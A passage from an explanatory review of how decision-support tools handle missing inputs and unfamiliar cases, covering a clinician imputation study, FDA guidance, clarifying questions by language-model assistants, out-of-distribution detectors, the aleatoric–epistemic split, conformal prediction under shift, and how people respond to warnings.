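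Another approach in the same kind of unit is to predict results that have not come back yet. *Real-time estimated Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score* used records from 5,351 patients in Singapore to estimate the parts of a standard organ failure score that are slow to arrive, and included the uncertainty of those estimates in its risk assessment. Because the missing results will eventually arrive, staff have to decide whether to act now or wait for them.

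### What clinicians made of estimated inputs

In *The use of imputation in clinical decision support systems* (2024), Haitjema, Nijman and colleagues asked 17 clinicians at a Dutch hospital to use a cardiovascular risk tool with some inputs missing. Thirteen completed the study. The tool filled each gap with the most likely value given the patient's other inputs. It needed only the averages of the inputs in past patients and how they vary together, so it could run without access to other patients' records.

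The screen showed each estimated input with a 95% interval, or a probability for yes-or-no inputs such as diabetes. The clinicians did not see a range for the resulting ten-year risk.

Each clinician worked through three invented cases built from real patient data. The researchers chose cases with a risk of around 15%, the tool's usual treatment threshold. The clinicians judged the estimates and then saw the true values.

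| Share of clinicians who | Blood pressure and CRP missing | CRP, cholesterol and time since first event missing | Blood pressure, diabetes and anti-clotting drugs missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| were comfortable predicting risk from the estimates | 67% | 29% | 15% |
| found the error in the risk acceptable once they saw the true values | 80% | 23% | 92% |
| were comfortable predicting risk after seeing the true values | 60% | 23% | 54% |
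| would use the estimates to choose treatment | 18% | 8% | 15% |

(CRP, or C-reactive protein, is a blood marker of inflammation.)

Most clinicians found the estimated values realistic, except for the time since the patient's first cardiovascular event, which 47% found realistic. They were still not comfortable with the risks, however, and showing the intervals generally made them less comfortable. In written comments, they complained that the intervals were too wide or included impossible values such as negative numbers.

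Haitjema and colleagues conclude that clinicians need more accurate estimates before they will use them in routine care. But much of the clinicians' discomfort seems to have been a reasonable response to what the screen showed. When the risk was close to 15%, a small error in an input could move the patient across the treatment threshold, so a wide interval was a good reason not to choose treatment yet. In the case where the clinicians later judged the error unacceptable, few had been comfortable.

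They also prioritized inputs much as a value-of-information analysis would. In the case with the most missing values, 93% wanted to measure cholesterol and 13% CRP. They explained that cholesterol was too important to estimate, while CRP had little influence on treatment. Across the three cases, 77% to 87% would use the method for similar patients, for example to decide on further tests.

The display also showed intervals that included negative blood values, which can't occur and give clinicians a reason to doubt everything else on the screen. Its probabilities for yes-or-no inputs were hard to use too, because a doctor can't easily work out how "diabetes: 20%" affects a patient's risk. The screen could instead give the risk for each answer, such as "13% without diabetes, 18% with it" (invented figures), so the doctor would see at once that asking about diabetes is worthwhile.

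The largest omission was the range for the risk itself. A wide interval for CRP may affect the risk much less than a narrower one for cholesterol. Clinicians who saw only the intervals for the inputs had to judge those effects from experience.

In the case with diabetes missing, only 15% of the clinicians were comfortable before they saw the true values (the paper's text gives 18%), yet 92% later accepted the error in the risk. This doesn't show that they were too cautious, because a small error in one case doesn't mean the estimate was safe to act on beforehand. Testing whether the clinicians' comfort matched the accuracy of the estimates would take many cases. The study also measured opinions, not treatment decisions, and with about 15 people, each answer moves the percentages by six or seven points.

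More accurate estimates would help, but the available inputs limit how accurate they can be. If the other inputs explain only 11% of the variation in blood pressure, as in the study of people who use stimulants, no imputation method that relies on them can replace a cuff reading. For a patient at the treatment threshold, the screen can help most by showing which measurement could settle the decision.

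### What designers and regulators ask for

*Explainability + Trust*, a chapter of design advice from Google's PAIR research team, advises designers to tell users when a lack of data could make a recommendation worse. Its example is an app that suggests running routes. The chapter recommends telling an evening runner that the routes do not take street lights into account, instead of displaying only "Be careful on your evening run."

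The better message gives the runner something to check, and she may already know which streets are dark. More generally, Google PAIR says that people who know which data a system uses can tell when they have an important fact that it lacks, and are then less likely to trust it too much.

The street lights differ from the ward's frailty score because the app never uses them for anyone. It therefore has no records from which to calculate how much they matter, and can do little more than tell users that it doesn't consider them. A tool built to use an input can also tell users how much it matters when that input is missing, because the developer can compare predictions with and without it.

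Telling people that a system's inputs are weak may also make them trust it less. According to *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Lim and Dey found in 2011 that confidence and trust can drop significantly when people see that the inputs are very uncertain. Google PAIR accepts that people may rely less on a particular prediction, but expects them to use the product more in the long run because they will be disappointed less often. A short experiment can't test that expectation because it concerns months of use.

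In the United States, whether a tool tells doctors about missing inputs can affect how the government regulates it. The law exempts clinical decision support software from medical device rules if it meets four criteria. One is that health professionals must be able to review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. The version of FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) issued on 29 January explains how developers can meet this criterion.

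FDA recommends that the output include what is known and unknown about the patient, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values." It also recommends that developers list the inputs the software needs and explain in plain language how to obtain them and why they matter. The information most relevant to the decision should come first, with further detail available on request, to avoid overloading the reader.

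Of the five signals, naming the missing input seems to be the minimum that fits this advice. FDA does not ask developers here to show a range with and without the input, or to identify the input most worth obtaining. A short message about frailty fits the instruction to put decision-relevant information first better than a list of every empty field in the record. The guidance is not binding, and developers can meet the criterion in other ways.

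The exemption does not cover software for critical, urgent decisions, because FDA does not think a doctor making one has time to review the basis for a recommendation. Software that uses near real-time measurements to predict deaths in hospital and prompt an immediate response therefore remains a medical device, however clearly it marks the gaps in its data. The law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA left unclear which decisions count as time-critical. The exemption also excludes software that gives recommendations to patients instead of professionals.

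### When a question leaves something out

People who ask a language-model assistant for advice often omit something that the answer depends on. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, treats this as a new form of the missing-input problem. For example, someone may ask when the first Harry Potter film came out without saying in which country. The paper cites an earlier finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google searches were ambiguous in this way.

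The ward's tool has a fixed list of inputs, so it can detect an empty field. A conversation has no such list, and the number of details that might matter is unlimited. The assistant may also be unsure what task the user has in mind. Someone who pastes in a contract and writes "shorten this" could want a summary or a contract with fewer clauses. Kirchhof and colleagues express this as

P(*y* | *x*) = ∫ P(*y* | *t*) P(*t* | *x*) d*t*

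where *x* is the conversation so far, *y* is the next piece of the answer and *t* is a task the user might mean. The formula averages over the possible tasks, weighted by how likely each one is. The ward's 26% chance of a long stay comes from the same kind of average, taken over possible frailty scores. In both cases, a single average can hide the fact that the right response depends on one unknown.

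Kirchhof and colleagues describe three extremes that an assistant should avoid: asking so many questions that the user loses interest, giving a vague or very long answer that covers every possibility, and filling in missing information with an unstated assumption. They argue for something in between but did not test the alternatives on users.

In the ward example, suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to book a place for a patient with an average marker but does not mention how frail the patient is. The assistant has the same formula as the ward's tool.

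| Reply | Example | Expected cost if the nurse has the score | Expected cost if nobody can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | "What is the frailty score?" | 0.16, plus the time for another exchange | 0.74, if the assistant then allows for the unknown score |
| Conditional answer | "Book if the frailty score is above 0.4, or if you can't get one" | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| Silent assumption | "Don't book. The expected stay is 8 days" | 1.05 | 1.05 |

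The silent assumption is the worst because the assistant assumes the patient has average frailty and ignores the possibility of a very long stay. The nurse can't correct the mistake because she can't see from the reply that frailty mattered. Adding "assuming average frailty" would at least let her notice the assumption.

The conditional answer works as well as the question here and saves an exchange, but only because just one detail is missing. With five missing yes-or-no details, a complete conditional answer would need up to 32 branches. Asking about the most important detail would halve that number. Conditional answers also require the user to know which branch applies, and Kirchhof and colleagues point out that users may not have the missing information. They add that some people, such as young students, may need more help from the assistant to describe what they want.

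An unstated assumption does little harm when the missing detail wouldn't change the answer. For the patient with a predicted stay of 16 days, an assistant could recommend booking without wasting the nurse's time on a question about frailty.

Kirchhof and colleagues suggest choosing questions by estimating mutual information, which measures how much an answer is expected to reduce uncertainty. This should stop an assistant from asking for something the user has already provided, which it might otherwise do because such questions are common in its training data. But reducing uncertainty doesn't always improve the decision. In the ward's formula, the frailty score reduces uncertainty about the length of stay equally for the 8-day and 16-day patients, but it is worth asking for only for the 8-day patient. When the assistant can tell what the user has to decide, it should prefer the question whose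 answer is most likely to change that decision.

Models also have to detect that something is missing before they can ask for it. The best model in a benchmark that Kirchhof and colleagues cite, a version of GPT-3.5, detected ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. People judged only 53% of the follow-up questions helpful. That model is several generations old, so the figures are a poor guide to current assistants. Newer models still face the underlying problem, because more training data can't reveal what a particular user left out.

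## Telling knowledge from guessing on unfamiliar cases

A patient's record can be complete and still describe someone unlike anyone in the data the tool learned from. The tool will still make a prediction, often a confident one.

### Why a model can be confident far from its data

Suppose the ward's tool calculates the chance of a stay over 10 days from the frailty score alone, with the formula log-odds = 2 × frailty − 1. (Log-odds are the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the chance.) The developer fitted this formula to patients with scores between −2 and 2. A score of 1 gives log-odds of 1, which is a chance of 73%. If a nurse types 10 by mistake, the log-odds are 19 and the chance is above 99.9999%. The chance is this high only because the formula continues in a straight line far beyond the scores in the data.

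Many neural networks behave the same way. ReLU networks, which are very common, fit their data with a function made of straight pieces joined at bends. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) explains that an input far enough out in any direction lies beyond all the bends, where a single straight piece determines the output. The scores for the different answers usually spread further apart as the input moves outwards, so the probability of the leading answer approaches 1. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found that such networks almost always give high confidence there. The 2023 paper proposes adding an extra category that takes over the probability far from the data.

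An input doesn't have to be extreme to cause this problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) describes what can happen when a model trained to tell cats from dogs is given a picture of an airplane. The model learned only the features that separate cats from dogs, so if the airplane happens to have some of the dog features, the model can confidently label it a dog.

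### Three ways a case can differ from the past

| What changed | Example on the ward | Can the inputs reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| One input is unusual | A very frail patient has a very low marker, although the two normally rise together | Yes, from that patient's record |
| The population changed | The ward starts taking transfers, and half its patients are now frail | Yes, but often only by comparing many new patients with past ones |
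| The relation between inputs and outcome changed | A new home-care service lets every patient leave two days earlier | No |

An unusual patient doesn't mean that the population has changed, since any large group includes a few unusual people. A population can also change without any single patient looking unusual.

The last row is the most dangerous for a tool that monitors only its inputs. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, set out the best possible score for separating new cases from familiar ones:

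score = *p*(new)(*x*) / *p*(old)(*x*)

Here *p*(new)(*x*) is how common the inputs *x* are in the new population, and *p*(old)(*x*) is how common they were in the training data. The formula does not include outcomes, so if the home-care service opens but the same kinds of patients keep arriving, the score is 1 for everyone. Even a perfect detector of this kind would find nothing.

The tool's ranges would still miss most actual stays after the change. If its errors had a standard deviation of 1 day before the change, its 90% range was the prediction plus or minus 1.64 days. When every stay becomes two days shorter, that range contains only about 36% of actual stays. Staff can discover the problem by comparing predictions with outcomes, or the developer can learn of it when someone tells them about the new service.

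### What the detectors measure

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence, flagging a case when the probability of the leading answer is below a cut-off. It requires no extra model, and Li, Lu and colleagues report that it still does about as well as more elaborate methods on standard tests. But it measures only whether the model is unsure which of its known answers to choose. It would flag a patient with a 50% chance of a long stay even if thousands of past patients were just like them, and it would miss the patient with a mistyped frailty score of 10.

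Another approach is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. In a deep ensemble, the models have the same design and training data but start from different random settings and receive the data in a different order. The average of their outputs is the prediction, and the spread measures the uncertainty. Developers hope that the outputs will be similar on familiar cases, where the training data constrain them, and differ on unfamiliar ones. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on models that stand in for engineering simulations, points out that this method never compares the new input with the training inputs. Developers therefore have to test whether the outputs differ on unfamiliar cases.

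The models in an ensemble sometimes agree even on unfamiliar cases. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) studied ensembles of models for data with a network structure. The models continued to agree when the inputs changed and their errors grew, because they computed nearly the same function despite having different internal weights. Larger models may make this worse. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), each member of an ensemble was itself a smaller ensemble. As those smaller ensembles grew, their averages became more alike, and the method got worse at recognising unfamiliar images. Wider individual networks showed a similar pattern.

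The third approach does compare the new case with the training data. One common measure is Mahalanobis distance:

*d* = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

*μ* is the average of the training inputs, and Σ describes how much they vary and how they vary together. Suppose frailty and the marker are on the standardized scale used earlier, with a correlation of 0.8. A patient with a score of 2 on both has a distance of 2.1, and if the inputs are normally distributed, about 11% of patients are at least that far from the average. A patient with a frailty score of 2 and a marker of −2 has a distance of 6.3, which almost no patient would reach. Each value is unremarkable alone, so checking one input at a time would miss the unusual combination.

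For images and text, developers usually measure distance between a network's internal features instead of the raw inputs, which brings back the airplane problem. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The features of dogs and cats overlapped so much that Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In larger networks, keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the features that helped detect one kind of unfamiliar image made the detector worse at others, and developers don't know in advance which kind the network will see.

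Directly estimating density, meaning how common an input is in the training data, can also be unreliable. Li, Lu and colleagues cite studies in which models built to do this rated images from an unfamiliar collection as more likely than images like those they were trained on.

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a wine experiment to show how much a detector's success depends on the kind of change. The researchers trained models on chemical measurements of white wine, then added red wine. Red wine is chemically far from most white wine, so Mahalanobis distance separated the two with an AUROC of 0.98. When the researchers picked red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, distance scored only 0.54. A classifier trained on examples of both colours still scored 0.95, so the measurements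 could distinguish the colours. Among the methods trained only on white wine, ensemble disagreement did best, but it reached only 0.67.

A detector can score well on such a test and still raise many false alarms. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, or 495 patients, so only about 15% of flagged patients are unfamiliar.

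### The entropy split

When several models give different probabilities, a standard formula divides the uncertainty in their average into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. It uses entropy, which for a yes-or-no outcome with probability *p* is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

Entropy is measured in bits. It is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 when the outcome is certain. With *M* models that give probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₘ, and an average of *p̄*, the split is

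H(*p̄*) = (1/*M*) Σ H(*p*ᵢ) + epistemic part

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models is the aleatoric part, because that much uncertainty would remain on average even if we knew which model was right. The epistemic part is the rest, and it grows as the models disagree more.

| Chance of a long stay according to the models | Average | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
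|---|---|---|---|---|
| All give 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Half give 5% and half give 95% | 50% | 1 bit | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| All give 95%, for an unfamiliar patient | 95% | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

A screen that shows only the average would display 50% in both of the first two rows. The ward should book a rehabilitation place either way, because 50% is well above its 20% threshold, but the way to reduce the uncertainty differs. If all the models give 50%, data from more patients like this one probably won't help, though a new kind of information about this patient might. If half give 5% and half give 95%, data from similar patients could show which half is right.

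Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, turned this idea into a procedure. Their system accepts a diagnosis if the conformal prediction set contains only that diagnosis. Otherwise, it compares epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. If the epistemic part is at least as large, the system requests labels on similar cases and retrains the model. If the aleatoric part is larger, it requests the next kind of data about the patient, from cheapest to most expensive. In their hospital example, the order is the medical record, standard laboratory tests, then microbiological cultures.

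Aleatoric uncertainty depends on which inputs are used, so a doctor can often reduce it by ordering a test. Conformal coverage is only an average, so prediction sets with a single diagnosis could be wrong more often than the stated coverage suggests.

In the third row of the table, the models were trained on no patient like this one, but they all extrapolate in the same direction and predict 95%. The epistemic part is zero, so a detector based on disagreement doesn't flag the case, even though the prediction is a guess. Total uncertainty is also lower than in the other two cases, so a detector based on confidence would miss it as well. Only a comparison with the training data could flag it. The graph networks likewise agreed with one another while their errors grew.

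### The case against a clean split

Researchers don't agree on what epistemic uncertainty should measure. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a model that has narrowed the chance of an outcome to either 0 or 1, much like the second row of the table. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if defined as disagreement, but close to its minimum if defined by how many explanations still fit the data, because only two are left. If it is defined by distance from the training data, it depends on how many similar cases were in that data.

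The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is also unclear. If a developer fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Kirchhof and colleagues note that some researchers count this error as aleatoric because no straight line could remove it, while others count it as epistemic because a better model could. A hospital that labels the error irreducible might never try a better model.

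*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) objects that the entropy formula only estimates how much uncertainty more data would remove, and that these estimates can be far off when there is little data. This is a separate problem, which would remain even if everyone used the formula. Suppose a tool has no data about a type of patient and treats every risk of a long stay from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. The average risk is 50%, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. The average entropy over all the possible risks is 0.72 bits, so the formula classes 72% of the uncertainty as aleatoric, meaning that more data would not remove it. But if every patient of this type turns out to have a long stay, more data will have removed all of the uncertainty.

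The paper found the same kind of error in simple models that could do the calculation exactly, and the error shrank as the data grew. The split is therefore least reliable for unfamiliar patients, for whom staff would most want it.

Such estimates are hard to check because nobody knows the true amounts of uncertainty in real data. Wizgall and colleagues therefore took the inputs from 13 real datasets and generated the outcomes themselves, using processes whose uncertainty they could calculate. They measured a prediction's uncertainty by its posterior risk, which is the expected error averaged over all the explanations that remain plausible after seeing the data.

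With squared error, the epistemic part of this risk is the variance of the plausible expected values plus the squared distance between their average and the prediction. Suppose the data leave two equally plausible values for a patient's expected stay, 6 and 10 days. Their average is 8 and their variance is 4. A tool that predicts 12 days is 4 days from that average, which adds 16, for a total of 20. If every model in an ensemble predicts 12 days, their disagreement is zero even though the epistemic risk is 20.

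The researchers compared how well 17 methods ranked cases, where a rank correlation of 1 is perfect. Correlations ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for the epistemic part and from 0.42 to 0.86 for the aleatoric part. All the methods tracked the spread of plausible explanations more closely than they tracked the full epistemic part, because they tend to miss systematic prediction error. The benchmark covers only numerical outcomes and depends on the processes the researchers chose, but the best and worst methods were the same across all three families of processes.

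### Evidence that the two signals can differ

A common argument against the split is that the two estimates are often highly correlated. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so the two estimates put cases in much the same order. But Paplhám and colleagues note that the true amounts may also be correlated, for example if a model makes most of its avoidable mistakes on ambiguous cases. Wizgall and colleagues could check this with their data, in which the spread of plausible explanations and the aleatoric part had a true correlation of 0.42. Several ensembles gave estimates that were no more strongly correlated than that, and Wizgall and colleagues conclude that the problem is less severe than earlier work suggested.

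*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest example of separate signals for epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Its model rates restaurant reviews by first judging concepts such as food and service quality. Five small predictors share one language model, and the variation between their judgments is the epistemic signal. A separate output, trained on how often human annotators could not judge a concept, gives the aleatoric signal.

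In the version built on the language model RoBERTa, the epistemic signal correlated with the model's errors at 0.287, and the aleatoric signal correlated with the annotators' uncertainty at 0.785. The short review "Disappointing." shows how the two signals differ. The five predictors agreed and the model classified the review correctly, but the aleatoric signal was high because it's unclear from the review whether the food or the service was at fault.

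The stronger result depends on training the model on annotators' uncertainty. When the researchers removed the output trained this way, the correlation fell from 0.785 to 0.356, while the epistemic signal hardly changed. The experiment shows that a model can learn to predict human uncertainty when it has examples of it, but few clinical tools have several doctors' judgments on every training case. The correlation of 0.287 with errors is also too weak to justify treating low disagreement as proof that a prediction is right.

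Even critics of the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty see some use for it. Kirchhof and colleagues accept that it helps developers choose which new cases to label, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* reports that the epistemic part of the entropy formula works better for this than total uncertainty. A rough ranking is enough for choosing cases, because a poor choice wastes only some labelling effort. An uncertainty label shown on a screen is a claim about one patient, so it needs stronger support.

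### Which label an interface can defend

| Label | What it claims | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| "Few similar cases in the data" | The training data contain few patients like this one | The data and a stated definition of "similar" |
| "Our models disagree: 5% to 95%" | These particular models gave different answers | The models' outputs |
| "The model does not know" | The prediction is little better than a guess | Outcomes for many patients like this one |
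| "This outcome is unpredictable" | More data would not help | A reliable estimate of the aleatoric part |

"Few similar cases in the data" is the easiest warning about unfamiliarity to defend, because the developer can count the cases. "The model does not know" is a claim about the prediction's accuracy, and to support it the developer would need outcomes from similar patients, which the data lack.

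A patient can be unlike any in the data and still be easy to predict, and the model can make avoidable mistakes on a familiar one. Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 methods on data that many people had labelled, which let them estimate how much of each error a better model could have avoided. The methods that were best at finding avoidable errors were often not the best at finding unfamiliar inputs, and some methods ranked first on one test and last on another.

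The count of similar past cases should state which features were compared. "Of 10,000 past patients, 3 had a similar frailty score and marker" lets a doctor see that the comparison left out age and diagnosis. The interface should not label a case "familiar" when there is no flag, because the wine experiment shows that a case can be close to the data by one measure and still be different in kind.

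A developer can compare a new case with the data, check the model's confidence, and withhold the prediction if either check fails. Kirchhof and colleagues describe recent methods that work this way, and nobody has to decide which check is "epistemic". If the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, the most useful information to display would be the date the model was last checked against actual outcomes.

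### Why conformal guarantees lapse, and what can restore them

A 90% conformal range depends on the new patient's error being equally likely to fall at any rank among the held-out errors. If new patients are harder to predict, their errors will more often rank among the largest, and the ranges will miss more than 10% of stays while the interface still shows 90%.

Suppose 20% of the held-out patients are frail, and the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 3.16 days for them and 1 day for everyone else. If every patient gets a range of the same width, it must extend about 2.4 days on either side of the prediction to cover 90% of stays. If the ward then starts taking transfers, which raise the share of frail patients to half, the same range covers only about 77% of stays.

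Reweighting can correct this. Each frail held-out patient counts 2.5 times (50% divided by 20%), and each of the others counts 0.625 times (50% divided by 80%). The weighted errors then reflect the new population's mix of frail and other patients, so the range widens to about 4.1 days on either side and coverage returns to 90%. The exact method also weights the new patient's unknown error, which the ordinary method counts once.

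These weights are the same ratio that Paplhám and colleagues identify as the ideal score for detecting unfamiliar cases. The method has several requirements:

- The relation between inputs and outcome must be unchanged. Reweighting can't correct for the home-care service, because the old errors come from a time when patients stayed longer.
- Every kind of new patient must appear among the held-out cases. If the ward starts admitting children and the held-out data contain none, there is nothing to weight.
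- The weights must be right. In practice, the developer has to estimate them from a sample of new patients.
- There must be enough cases after weighting. In this example, 100 held-out patients provide only about as much information as 64 equally weighted ones.

Online adjustment instead corrects the range as outcomes arrive. In a simple version, the ward adds 0.45 days to each side after a stay falls outside the range and subtracts 0.05 days after a stay falls inside. One miss then balances nine hits, so the width settles where about 10% of stays are misses. After *T* patients,

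share of misses = 10% + (final half-width − starting half-width) / (0.5*T*)

After the home-care service opens, the half-width has to grow from 1.64 to about 3.3 days. The formula gives a miss rate of about 13% over the first 100 patients and about 10.3% over the first 1,000. The argument holds as long as the width stays within some limit, whatever caused the data to change. Online adjustment can therefore handle a changed relation, which reweighting can't.

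However, the method restores only an average over time and does not guarantee anything about the next patient. The first patients after a change get ranges that are too narrow. In this example, the ranges also stay centred two days too high until someone corrects the model itself. The method also needs outcomes quickly. The ward learns a patient's length of stay within days or weeks, but with a tool that predicts ten-year cardiovascular risk, it would take up to ten years to find out whether a patient stayed free of disease.

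A method can also reach its target on changed data without a guarantee that it will. *Adaptive Individual Uncertainty under Out-Of-Distribution Shift with Expert-Routed Conformal Prediction* (Badkul and Xie, 2025) presents TESSERA, a system that predicts how strongly possible drugs bind to proteins. TESSERA sends each case to four small networks called experts and combines their predictions. It estimates how hard the case is from either how much the experts disagree or how much error they predict. A conformal step then sets the width of the range for a given level of difficulty.

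TESSERA's 90% ranges contained the true value 91% of the time for molecules with core structures that were absent from the training and held-out data. Without the conformal step, ranges from the same signals contained the true value only 40% to 48% of the time, so disagreement alone poorly predicted the size of the errors.

But ordinary split conformal prediction also had 91% coverage on the new molecules, with slightly narrower ranges on average. The experts' contribution was wider ranges for harder molecules. The equal coverage suggests that this particular change in molecules did not make errors much larger than in the held-out data. Badkul and Xie acknowledge that theory does not guarantee coverage when the test molecules differ in this way, and name reweighting and online adjustment as next steps.

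### What is different for language models

The ward's developer can count similar patients because it has access to the training data. Most companies that sell language models don't publish their training data, so a doctor who asks an assistant about a rare drug interaction can't find out whether the model learned from a thousand reports on it or from none. A developer who builds a product on someone else's model usually can't either. Without the training data, a developer can't label an answer "few similar cases in the data" or use a detector that measures distance from that data.

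The model's own confidence and the agreement between its repeated answers are still available, but a model can repeat the same fabrication every time, as in the third row of the entropy table. Asking several models may not solve this, because models that learned from much of the same text can share its mistakes and gaps.

A conversation also makes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty harder to separate. Suppose the right dose depends on the patient's kidney function, which the doctor hasn't mentioned. Kirchhof and colleagues explain that this uncertainty is aleatoric given only the conversation so far, because nothing in it can reduce the uncertainty. But the assistant could ask about kidney function or look it up in the record, which makes the uncertainty reducible, and so epistemic. On one view they discuss, the uncertainty becomes aleatoric when the assistant stops asking questions, and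 epistemic again if it has another to ask.

They suggest that an assistant should explain in words which answers are possible, why it can't choose between them and what information would help. The doctor would learn more from that than from two numbers labelled "aleatoric" and "epistemic". But the explanation has to match the model's actual uncertainty, and a model can produce a plausible list of possibilities merely because similar lists were common in its training text.

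An interface can still make claims about data it has access to. These claims are narrower than "the model does not know", and staff can check them. If the assistant searches the hospital's guidelines before it answers, the screen can display "no guideline found on this combination of drugs". If the model's developer has published the cutoff date of its training data, the screen can display a warning when a question concerns something more recent.

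## How people respond to warnings about unfamiliar cases

Suppose the ward's screen shows "Of 10,000 past patients, 3 had a similar frailty score and marker." The nurse now knows that the predicted stay is less reliable than usual, but not what to do about it. She could rely on her own judgment, look for more evidence or pass the case to someone else.

Looking for more evidence often takes little effort. For example, a frailty score of 10 may be a typing error that the nurse can correct from her notes. Relying on her own judgment helps only if it is better than the tool's prediction for this patient, and she may have little experience with such patients, since those who are rare in the training data may also be rare on the ward. She can also pass the case to a colleague, but this helps only if the colleague knows more than she does.

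### When people find the case unfamiliar too

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) measured how well people do on cases unfamiliar to a model. They left one kind of case out of the training data and used linear models, which are far simpler than most current AI systems.

In two of the three tasks, participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release or reoffend within two years. The models' training data included only defendants aged at least 25 or 26, so younger ones were unfamiliar. In the third task, participants identified a person's profession from a short online biography. The training biographies had at least 281 characters, so shorter ones were unfamiliar.

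Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and everyone judged 10 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases. The table compares the model with the group that had no help, using the same cases for both.

| Task | People, familiar cases | Model, familiar cases | People, unfamiliar cases | Model, unfamiliar cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial release | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
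| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time in the first two tasks. Neither the people nor the models did much better than that on unfamiliar defendants, so a warning to ignore the model would have gained almost nothing. In the profession task, such a warning would have lowered accuracy, because the model was less accurate than usual on short biographies but still about 8 percentage points more accurate than people working alone.

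The other five groups trained with explanations of the model, and three of them also saw its prediction for each case they judged. People agreed with the model about 10 points less often on unfamiliar defendants than on familiar ones. Agreement also fell among people who never saw the predictions, so much of the drop may have come from people and the model reaching different answers independently, rather than from scepticism about the model. In the reoffending task, agreement fell significantly in only one of the three groups that saw predictions. On short biographies, people tended to agree with the model slightly more, perhaps because the text gave them too little to judge by.

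On familiar cases, every group was less accurate than the model alone. The gap was generally smaller on unfamiliar cases, but no group did significantly better than the model.

Liu and colleagues tested whether interactive explanations would help people catch a model's mistakes. Some participants could change a defendant's age or number of prior arrests, or delete words from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. Interactive explanations did not improve accuracy or make people less likely to accept wrong predictions, compared with fixed explanations that highlighted important inputs. In the two tasks about defendants, participants with interactive explanations found them more useful, but were also more likely to name age, or race and sex, among the features that had influenced them most. This suggests that the explanations may have reinforced existing biases.

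None of these screens labelled a case as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues suggest, as a next step, showing people how similar a case is to the training data. In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin studied people's reliance on models when they know the population has changed.

### What a warning can add

*Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, tested a warning on participants who were adjusting an AI's predictions. Participants should have made larger adjustments for outliers, which are cases unlike the training data, than for ordinary cases.

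In an invented example of the mistake they expected, the ward's tool predicts stays that are 1 day too short for ordinary patients and 5 days too short for unusual ones. A nurse who adds 3 days to every prediction will overestimate ordinary patients' stays by 2 days and underestimate unusual patients' stays by 2 days.

People's predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones when they saw a mixture of ordinary cases and outliers than when they saw only one kind. In a second experiment, warning people about outliers cut this distance by an average of 35%. An endorsement, which told people that a case was ordinary, cut it by 28%, and using both messages cut it by 49%. In a third experiment, the messages still helped when some cases were only slightly outside the range of the training data.

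In the first experiment, the distance was about 2.4–2.8 times its level with one kind of case. Applying the 49% reduction would lower it to about 1.2–1.4 times that level. This is a rough comparison between separate experiments, but it suggests that the two messages together could remove most of the extra error.

The warning probably worked because participants already had some idea of how to adjust for each kind of case. They did much better when all the cases were outliers, so part of their difficulty was telling outliers from ordinary cases. A warning can solve that problem, but it can't give someone the knowledge to predict what a young defendant will do.

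People may also keep following an AI despite signs that it is unsure. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) found that people trusted wrong recommendations even when told that the system was not confident in its prediction. Four types of information about the system all increased people's trust in its recommendations. This may be because any extra detail makes a system look more thorough.

Experience with familiar cases could add to the problem. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that when people get little feedback on a model's accuracy, their reliance depends on how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. Those are likely to be familiar cases. A nurse could therefore come to trust a tool on routine patients and keep trusting it on an unusual patient, for whom that trust has no basis.

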